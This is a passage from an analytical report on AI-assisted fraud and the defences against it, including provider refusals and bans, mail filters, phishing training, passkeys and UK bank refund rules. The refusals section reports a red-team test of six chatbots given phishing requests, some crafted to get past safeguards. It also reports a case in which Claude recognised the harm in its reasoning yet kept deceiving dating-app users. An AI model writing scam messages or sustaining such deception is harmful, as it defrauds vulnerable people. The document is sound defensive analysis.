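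The Braunschweig phishing test gives limited support to the common security advice to post less about yourself, because the staff with the longest public profiles clicked least on AI-written emails. Shortening a long profile may therefore not help. In the Instagram study, 10 to 15 posts were enough for the models to infer most of what they could about a person, so someone with 300 posts would have to delete nearly all of them to make a difference.

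Removing all personal information from public view could help more. Personalization nearly doubled the click rate in Braunschweig, so a criminal who found nothing might get roughly half as many clicks. Few people can remove everything, especially if their employer lists them on its website. Long profiles may also become more useful to criminals, because the researchers attribute the weak result to how small models used the material, and stronger models may choose better details.

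Which facts are public probably matters more than how many. In the survey of American workers, mentioning a coworker and a shared project made phishing emails more persuasive, but mentioning a job title did not. An employer could keep staff names and titles on its website and remove the lists of who works on what. For an individual, the most persuasive details were often never public, such as an order number or an account balance, and only the company that holds them can keep them from leaking.

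## Model refusals and account bans

Even after criminals obtain leaked records, companies that run language models can train the models to refuse to write scam messages and can ban customers who use them for fraud. Bans have exposed several large scam operations, but no known study has measured how much fraud they prevent. Neither method works against criminals who run a model on their own computers.

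### What a provider can do

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that the developers consider harmful. Many providers also use a classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers and can block them even when the model would have complied. The model and the classifier both have to decide within seconds, usually from a single conversation.

Investigators at an AI company can review weeks of an account's activity and check which other accounts share its internet connection, then ban every account they can link to the operation. They can also share findings, such as web addresses, with other companies and the police. Google uses classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans for its Gemini models, and Anthropic describes a similar mix.

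### Why fraud is hard to refuse

Most of the work in a scam is ordinary office work, such as writing a polite email, sorting a spreadsheet by account balance or drafting a customer-service script in Spanish. Requests for this work don't look harmful in themselves, as a request for ransomware does. A scammer's message can match a real bank's warning about an unusual payment word for word, apart from the phone number. Heiding and Lermen point out that it is generally impossible to tell a sender's intention from the text alone.

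According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the scammers the company caught mostly asked for help with simple tasks such as translation, and most of their scams were old ones to which they had added AI.

Anthropic describes a more ambitious case in its September 2026 report. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude played about three-quarters of the people users could talk to. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more, so the studio earned more the longer they kept talking.

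The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible inside a conversation. In effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character. In a few, including some where a user had mentioned a serious illness, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the part. A companion app that told its customers they were talking to software could use much the same instructions honestly, so recognizing the fraud required knowing how the studio advertised the apps.

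Models refuse harmful requests more reliably when the harm is obvious. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages. Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable on the same user's smaller requests, which looked like normal web development.

Stricter refusals would also turn away people who need help, because someone who pastes in a suspicious text and asks for advice is sending the model the same words a scammer would want it to write. OpenAI has seen people use ChatGPT millions of times a month to check whether something is a scam, and estimates that this is up to three times as common as using it to run one. That ratio is probably too high, because OpenAI can count only the scammers it recognizes.

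### The test of six models and 108 older volunteers

In 2025, Reuters worked with Heiding and Lermen to test whether chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. The two researchers sent 40 requests to each of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A quarter of the requests openly asked for phishing, a quarter didn't state a criminal purpose, and the rest tried to get around the model's safeguards.

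Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers. It counted any answer containing usable phishing text as compliance, even if the answer said the text was for educational purposes only. It counted vague answers and offers to explain how to avoid phishing as refusals.

Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the four categories. Each model received only ten requests per category, so a result of seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The test used only English, and providers may have changed the models since. The test is better evidence that refusals varied widely between companies than of any one model's exact rate.

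Some chatbots complied without any persuasion. Meta's chatbot wrote an email offering older people free coffee, even though the stated goal of the request was to scam them.

In the second part of the test, the researchers sent AI-written emails to the 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that five chatbots wrote the nine different emails. The volunteers, who belonged to a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three.

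| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

(These add up to 269 emails, one more than the total that Heiding and Lermen give.)

Carrier Management (2025), which republished the Reuters report, notes that the study wasn't designed to rank the chatbots by how well they deceive people. With so few emails, ChatGPT's zero clicks are consistent with a true click rate of up to about 10%, higher than the rate for Meta AI. The emails also made different offers, and free coffee may be more tempting than the others.

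One of the people who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently come close to losing money in a real phishing scam. His bank had declined the payment.

All five chatbots wrote at least one of the nine emails, including ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers' models refused most often in the first part of the test. A scammer who sends everybody the same text needs only one success. If a model refused 90% of requests at random, someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one email. A model would have to refuse almost every time to stop a persistent scammer.

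No known study has repeated the test with the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether refusals have become more reliable.

### Fraud in the providers' own reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they find. These reports give the best view of how fraudsters use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scams that probably operated from Cambodia. In one, a fake dating agency advertised to young Indonesian men on social media, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to staff, who used ChatGPT to press them into paying for a series of "tasks". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from that person at the end.

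The second operation was a recovery scam. It invented at least six law firms, imitated the FBI's complaint center and offered to recover victims' money in return for advance payments such as a 15% "service fee". The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, and also to produce fake lawyers' registration records. Some of the material encouraged victims to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would discourage them from asking anyone else for advice.

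OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers a third Cambodian network, which combined romance, investment and gambling scams with fake police fines. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets, and its members wrote about individual victims losing thousands of dollars.

The sums in these reports come from the scammers' own messages to ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify them. A scam worker who has to meet a quota has a reason to exaggerate them.

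None of the three networks is known to have used leaked data. OpenAI thinks advertising was a key reason the dating scam reached people, and concludes more generally that AI-written content was not the decisive factor in the operations it studied. This fits the evidence that fluent text alone adds little persuasion. OpenAI's conclusion may not apply when AI is used to profile stolen records, as with the hacking forum member who Anthropic found was feeding stealer logs to Claude.

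Google's reports mainly cover government hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes "rapport-building phishing", in which an attacker uses a model to keep up a believable conversation before sending anything harmful. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a character or scenario that would get the person to respond. A fraudster could do the same with a customer record.

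The same report describes fake web pages that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to steal customers' logins. Someone probably built them with Lovable, a service that writes software from plain-language instructions. AI can help with phishing even when a person writes the email, and a company that looks only for phishing text would miss this use.

### The fall in phishing among banned accounts

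*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking techniques. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while looking up accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%. They see a shift from preparing attacks toward working inside networks that attackers have already entered.

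The 832 accounts are not good evidence that criminals are losing interest in AI-written phishing, because hackers may have moved the writing to other models or may already have templates that work. The accounts are also not a random sample, since Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to classify. Anthropic banned all of them for hacking, and about 80% of the users misused Claude Code, its programming tool, so a scam worker who has a chatbot translate love letters would probably not be among them.

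### Criminals who switch models

The studio behind the dating apps used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies for the real people it had hired. Each provider sees only how its own models are used, so no company could see the whole operation until Anthropic told the others what it had found.

People can also return after a ban. OpenAI reports that large scam centers often try to start again, with some changes to avoid detection. In a case unrelated to fraud, the operator of a service that gave researchers hidden access to Claude was back within days of a ban.

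Some criminals prepare for bans. The dating studio got its access through resellers that rotated accounts. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes tools that register accounts automatically and others that pool many accounts, so that losing one has little effect.

Commercial software can make it even easier to switch between AI providers. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined programs used in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program, which managers can use to monitor workers' screens, connects to more than 20 AI models and model providers, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If one provider cuts off a user, they can pick another. A second program translates chats into more than 100 languages and has a role-play assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that can help a worker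 pass as an expert in a given profession.

In such cases the provider's customer may be the software company, with the scammers hidden behind it. Di Girolamo recommends that providers check customers' identities before letting them connect software to a model, and that they set up standard ways to report abuse. To be of much use, identity checks would also have to cover resellers and stolen access keys, as the dating studio's accounts show.

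### Models that nobody can switch off

The most serious limit of refusals and bans is that criminals don't need a hosted model. The largest phishing experiment, at the university in Braunschweig, ran on small open-weight models and one rented graphics card, so no refusal or ban by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could have stopped it. About 10% of the recipients clicked.

Before releasing an open-weight model, its maker can train it to refuse harmful requests. After release, the maker can't ban anyone from using the copies people have already downloaded or fix a weakness in them.

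Cases outside fraud show the same problem. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it wasn't affected when Anthropic banned the consultant. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

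### The case for refusing anyway

The main argument for refusals and bans is that many criminals still use hosted models, even though they have alternatives. The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed most recently all used ChatGPT, and two Burmese men told Reuters that it was used in other compounds too, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). A scam worker with a daily quota may have neither the technical skill nor the time to set up a private model.

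Even people who sell AI tools to criminals rely on hosted models. Google found that Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind it. Google's analysts conclude that criminals struggle to build their own models.

Criminals can write emails with open-weight models, which cost about 3 cents per email in the Braunschweig experiment, so refusals can't raise the cost far above that. Refusals can only deny criminals the advantage of a stronger model. If the best hosted models could match the human writer in that experiment, perfect refusals would deprive criminals of about 14 clicks per 100 emails until open-weight models caught up. This is a guess based on one experiment.

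The difference may be larger for long conversations. The scam bot that won volunteers' trust over a week of chatting ran on hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No known study has tested whether a small open-weight model could do as well.

Using a hosted model also leaves evidence. Someone who wants a separate email for each of 10,000 hotel guests has to send the provider 10,000 guest records. A provider that noticed could ban the account and warn the hotel, which might not yet know about the leak. Personalized fraud is easier to spot in this respect than mass phishing, which needs only one request. But detection depends on the provider keeping records of what customers send, and some business services don't keep any.

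The scammers' own files could also help victims. The fake dating agency's daily reports listed each target, which is the information a bank or the police would need to warn them. OpenAI shared its findings on the July network with other companies and the authorities, but doesn't mention anyone contacting the targets. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of how the dating apps had hidden their payment system from app store reviewers, which could help the stores find similar apps.

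Measuring how much fraud refusals and bans prevent would take data from more than one company. WhatsApp, for example, could count how many people a scam network messaged in the weeks before and after OpenAI banned the network's accounts, and compare the change with that of networks that kept their access. Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider requiring AI companies to monitor for this kind of abuse and making them liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Liability would give the companies a strong reason to collect such data, although victims would struggle to prove which model, if any, wrote the message that deceived them.

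## Filters, training, login security and payment checks

After a criminal has sent a message, the mail filter, the reader, the login page and the bank can each still stop the fraud. Researchers have mostly tested filters and training by counting emails and clicks, which gives little evidence about financial losses. The best evidence on these losses comes from the United Kingdom, where scam payments fell after banks had to start refunding most victims, although other causes may explain part of the fall.

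### Mail filters

An ordinary mail filter checks whether the sender or the links have a bad record and whether the same text is going to many people. Personalized phishing gets past the last check because every email is different. The commercial filter at the university in Braunschweig flagged one of 3,949 phishing emails, and Czybik and colleagues conclude that language alone is rarely enough to identify such emails.

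They also point out that the campaign reused a set of invented senders, so once one employee had reported an email, a filter could have blocked others from the same sender. This makes quick reports valuable, but American workers in the phishing survey were less inclined to report emails that contained more personal details. A criminal can also spread a campaign over more senders, though this means buying more web addresses.

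### Language models as filters

A language model can read an email and judge whether its request makes sense, which older filters can't do. Between July and September 2024, Heiding and colleagues gave five models 20 emails each. The models did better when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked its intention, but the question about suspicion also led Mistral's model to flag many legitimate emails.

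The researchers ran the two most promising models on 381 emails and counted an email as flagged if the model rated it more than 50% likely to be suspicious.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 18% | 100% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |
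| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| All phishing | 363 | 26% | 97% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |

Claude caught nearly all the fraudulent emails and raised no false alarms, while GPT-4o, a model of similar age, missed most of the emails, including 86% of those it had written itself.

The test's weak point is that it included only 18 legitimate emails. None was wrongly flagged, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%. At a company that receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of them spear phishing, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails would hold back about 100 of them a day to catch those ten, and one that flags 10% would hold back about 1,000. Staff would soon ask for such a filter to be switched off. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their set of emails is too unbalanced to show how a model would perform as a general mail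 filter.

The models could also see the sender's address, and Claude often mentioned it in its explanations. The researchers sent their phishing emails from a made-up web address. A criminal who has broken into a hotel's email account can write to guests from the hotel's real address, so Claude would lose one of its best clues.

Screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, depending on the model. Heiding and colleagues estimate that most models would save more than they cost, but the attacker still has the cost advantage. If one email in 1,000 is spear phishing, the company spends $3 to $9 on screening for each spear phishing email, while the criminal spends about 3 cents writing it.

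Mail filters also don't cover phone calls, text messages or WhatsApp chats. The first message in a romance scam is usually just a friendly greeting, which no filter could fairly block.

### The hospital training trial

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The most informative test of this practice, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months in 2023.

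The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, each in a general version or one adapted to the email they had fallen for.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four trained groups |
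|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower, with a confidence interval from 5% to 14%, so the effect is real but small. The content of the email mattered far more. People were about 19 times as likely to click on an email about a new vacation policy as on a password notice.

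Training also helps less than personalization helps criminals. Personalizing the emails in Braunschweig added four to five clicks per 100 delivered. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different workplaces, but it suggests that this kind of training would not cancel out the effect of AI-written spear phishing.

Ho and colleagues found two likely reasons for the weak result. First, only people who click see the lesson, and about 10% of the staff clicked on a typical email, so most employees got no lesson that month. Second, the people who did click rarely paid attention. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

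People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than people who started one but didn't finish. With the static pages, each extra lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. People had to click several times to complete several lessons, which probably explains part of this increase. The hospital's separate yearly security course made no measurable difference, however recently someone had taken it.

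### Why other training studies look better

Studies without a control group often report much larger gains. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a company sent its staff a phishing test every month of 2024, and the share who fell for the tests dropped by about half. But the emails changed during the year. Click rates at the hospital varied so much between emails that a few less convincing ones toward the end could have produced the same drop even if staff had learned nothing.

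Another problem is that training goes to people who have just clicked. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 17 tests on 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one test email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked. As with repeat fraud victims, either the first click made the next one more likely or the same people click more often.

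Hydari and colleagues estimate that one click raises the chance of the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, after adjusting for stable differences between people and for their earlier clicks. They conclude that those stable differences explain most repeat clicking. That holds at the lower end of their range, but at 7.1 points the previous click would account for about two-thirds of the raw gap between people who clicked last time and people who didn't.

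The design of the lesson also seemed to matter. The extra risk after a click largely disappeared when the page explained how phishing plays on emotions or urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased the risk. People who engaged with the lesson also went on to click more often than people who closed it, possibly because clicking had done them no harm. The university showed the lesson to everyone who clicked, so this study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking.

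### Training on personalized messages

Training against personalized phishing should instead teach that a correct personal detail doesn't prove a message is genuine. *Engineered Persuasion* recommends teaching this and comparing job-specific training with generic training, but it did not run such a trial.

No known trial has measured whether training on personalized messages reduces clicks on them. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) comes closest, with a small pilot of customized training. Participants, all from a university, averaged 93 on a quiz after the customized training, 85 after a commercial course and 82 with no training. The gap is modest, and a quiz is a poor test of how people handle a busy inbox. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier studies found that people score better on such quizzes right after training but fall back to their old level within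 four or five months.

Workplace training also misses many of the people who lose the most. Retired people have no employer to send them test emails, and some older people lose their savings through phone calls rather than work email.

### Passkeys and hardware keys

Some people will click on phishing links, and login security is designed to make those clicks harmless. A fake page can collect a password because the user types it in. It can also collect a code sent by text message, which the criminal then enters on the real site before it expires.

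A passkey removes the secret that a user could give away. When a customer creates one for their bank, their phone or computer generates two linked numbers, called keys. It sends the public key to the bank and keeps the private key to itself. At each login, the following happens:

1. The bank's website sends the device a new random number.
2. The browser tells the device the address of the website that is asking.
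3. The device looks for a passkey created at that address. If it has one, it uses the private key to sign the number.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A copy of the bank's login page at another address fails at the third step because the device has no passkey for that address, however convincing the email was, and the customer has nothing to type. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer or touches a phone, works the same way and keeps the private key inside it.

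This would protect people like the victims whom Oest and colleagues tracked, who gave away their logins on phishing pages. But a passkey protects an account only if there is no easier way in. Many companies keep a password as a backup, and a criminal can try to steal that password or persuade the company's support staff to reset the account. Malware on the victim's computer can also copy a session cookie after the login, which lets the criminal into the account without the passkey.

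Passkeys don't prevent fraud in which the victim sends the money. Someone deceived by a fake broker logs in to their bank with their own passkey, and the bank correctly confirms their identity. Account takeovers made up less than 2% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, while investment fraud made up about 41%. Better login security could prevent more than 2% of losses, because stolen logins also play a part in other categories, such as fake payment requests from a hacked email account, but it could not prevent most reported losses.

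Czybik and colleagues recommend that organizations require a second proof of identity for all critical services, but they did not test this measure. No known study has measured how much money customers save when a bank moves them to passkeys.

### Name checks, holds and warnings

When the victim is sending the money, the bank is the last party that can stop the payment. In a payee-name check, the customer types the name and account number of the person they mean to pay, and their bank asks the receiving bank whether the two match. Someone who thinks she is paying the tax office sees that the account belongs to someone else.

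The largest British banks introduced payee name checks from 2020, and these covered about 90% of transfers before smaller firms joined, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). British consumers still lost £460 million in 2023 to scams in which they made the transfer themselves. The checks may have prevented much larger losses, but many scams still get past them. A fraudster can explain a mismatch in advance ("it's our safe account, so it shows a staff member's name"). Many victims of investment scams first move money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, where the name matches.

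Banks also hold suspicious payments and warn the customer. Several told Frontier Economics that they used to react mainly to large amounts but now look at the customer's usual behavior and the likely type of scam. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff call the customer to break the scammer's "spell". Speed matters because stolen money moves on quickly. Under current British rules, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

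Banks have several chances to intervene in a long scam. British romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize what is happening, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. But a fraudster who knows the victim's balance and recent payments can pose as the bank and coach the victim through the real bank's warnings.

British banks say they prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted (Payment Expert, 2026). The 70p figure appears to leave out scams, because it is correct only if the losses counted are the £703.4 million that criminals took without the customer's approval, mostly through card fraud. Including the £576.4 million that customers sent to scammers would lower the figure to 57p.

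### The British refund rule

Since October 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorized push payment scams, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a transfer. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money covers half. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks objected. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of claims.

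A bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and refuse claims from customers who were very careless, but it can do neither if a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover card payments, foreign transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The rule changed the most for receiving banks. Before it, they generally paid nothing when a scammer used one of their accounts, so they had little financial reason to look for such accounts. Some payment firms also refunded few of their own customers. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while most of the others refunded 17%.

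Published refund rates now range from 61% to 97% because they count different losses:

| Share refunded | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 97% | Claims that the rule covers, as reported by Which? |
| 88% | Money lost in claims that the rule covers, October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 65% | All money lost to scams over the main bank transfer system in the rule's first year (54% before) |
| 61% | All scam losses that banks recorded in 2025, including business and foreign payments |

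The 88%, or £316 million, comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), which wrote the rule. The 61% is calculated from figures in a Reuters report by Seers: £354.3 million returned out of £576.4 million lost. The lower two rates are a more realistic guide for a victim who has just lost money, because many people don't know whether their payment is covered. Refund rates also vary by bank, from 21% to 94%, although some of that gap reflects different record-keeping.

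### Did the refund rule reduce scams?

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to find out. The consultants collected monthly data from 23 payment firms and compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, allowing for the summer peak in scams. They counted scams by payment date and included only those that victims reported within six months, so that scams not yet reported wouldn't make the later period look better.

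On this measure, the value of scam payments was lower by 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, but rose again in 2025 as low-value purchase scams grew.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no control group. The consultants instead looked at which firms improved most. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the biggest fall was 23%, and some did not improve. This fits the idea that liability drove the change, since the firms with most to lose improved most. Firms with an unusually bad year tend to move back toward the average, which would produce some of this pattern anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five.

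Interviews also support this. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection software, payment holds and clearer warnings. Its losses were about half of what the firm itself had forecast, but it introduced all the measures together, so their separate effects can't be determined.

UK Finance disputes this. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows scam losses up 19% in 2025. The two counts can both be right, because UK Finance dates a loss by when the bank closed the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to come forward. Many claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. But the six-month limit means the evaluation misses many of the slowest scams, including long romance and investment scams. A language model that can chat for weeks might help criminals most with these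 scams, and nobody yet knows whether the rule reduced them.

Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to scams with foreign transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since before the rule. The consultants combine these effects in a yearly balance:

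| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scams | +£73 million |
| Extra costs for banks and payment firms | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| **Balance** | **+£17 million to +£29 million** |
| Slow-to-report scams, if they fell equally | +£18 million |
| Rise in foreign scams, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| **Balance with both** | **−£4 million to +£8 million** |

Frontier Economics argues that scams would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, so it expects the true balance to be positive. That is plausible, but the data aren't enough to test it. On the measured figures alone, the rule's benefits roughly equaled its costs, and it moved a good part of the losses from victims to banks.

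### Do refunds make people careless?

Banks had warned that people who expect a refund would take less care, but there is little sign of this so far. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and even fewer because the customer had invented the scam. But banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers are careful. Better evidence is that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, since people can hardly take more risks because of a rule they haven't heard of. People could still become less careful as more of them learn about it.

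Banks also object that they pay for frauds that begin on social media and phone networks. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, and it scheduled a formal consultation for December on changes to the rule, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

The UK was still the only country to require such refunds in June 2026, Seers reports, so no other country offers a direct comparison. Singapore makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they neglected set duties, but not when the victim approved the payment. Australia passed a law in 2025 that allows fines for banks, phone companies and online platforms that do too little against scams. No known study has measured how either country's rules affect losses.

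### Stopping the second payment

People who have already paid are in one respect the easiest to protect, because somebody often knows who they are. Langton and colleagues argue for intervening early. In their mail-fraud records, first payments of about $22 each made up only about $30 million of the $347 million total, so roughly nine-tenths of the money came from later payments.

Even if a warning had stopped each chronic victim only after the twentieth of an average 59 payments, it would have saved about $1,170 per person, or about $140 million in total. These rough estimates assume that the warning always works and that the victim doesn't start paying a different scammer.

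Real warnings are less effective. The warnings that Langton and DeLiema mailed out cut repeat victimization by 22%. If that meant 22% fewer repeat payments, the saving in these records would have been about $70 million. Their randomized trial is still the strongest evidence anywhere in the chain that a cheap measure aimed at individuals reduces repeated fraud.

### Operation Level Up

The FBI's Operation Level Up applies the same idea to much larger losses. Since early 2024, agents have identified people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams and warned them. In 2025 they notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed, according to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The FBI estimates that the operation saved victims more than $225 million that year. Agents also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention. By April 2026 the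 operation had notified almost 9,000 people and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026).

An estimate like this compares what people lost with what they would have lost without the call, which nobody can observe. An agency can estimate the second amount by asking victims how much more they planned to send, or by assuming that they would have gone on to lose as much as similar victims whom nobody warned. Both methods can overstate the savings, because some people would have become suspicious a week later and others had almost run out of money.

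The FBI's estimated savings come to about $60,000 for each person notified in 2025. If the 22% who already knew about the scam saved nothing, the other 78% would have saved about $76,000 each. The average loss in complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud is $117,000, so the estimate is right only if a typical victim had yet to lose a large part of that money when notified. That is possible for people whom agents reached early. Comparing the people notified with victims whom agents identified but couldn't reach would show whether it is true.

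The operation's calls also resemble a scam, because a stranger claims to work for the FBI and knows all about the victim's investment, as some recovery scammers do. A victim can check such a call by hanging up and phoning the FBI on its public number, and a real agent will not ask for a fee.

### Measures without a test on losses

No known study has measured how much money mail filters, AI detectors, workplace training or passkeys save. Payee-name checks, holds and bank warnings have been tested only together, through the British refund rule, so it isn't clear which of them banks should expand. A bank could find out fairly cheaply by showing a new warning to a random half of its customers and comparing the scam losses each half reported over the next 18 months. It would learn more from this than from any of the click tests.
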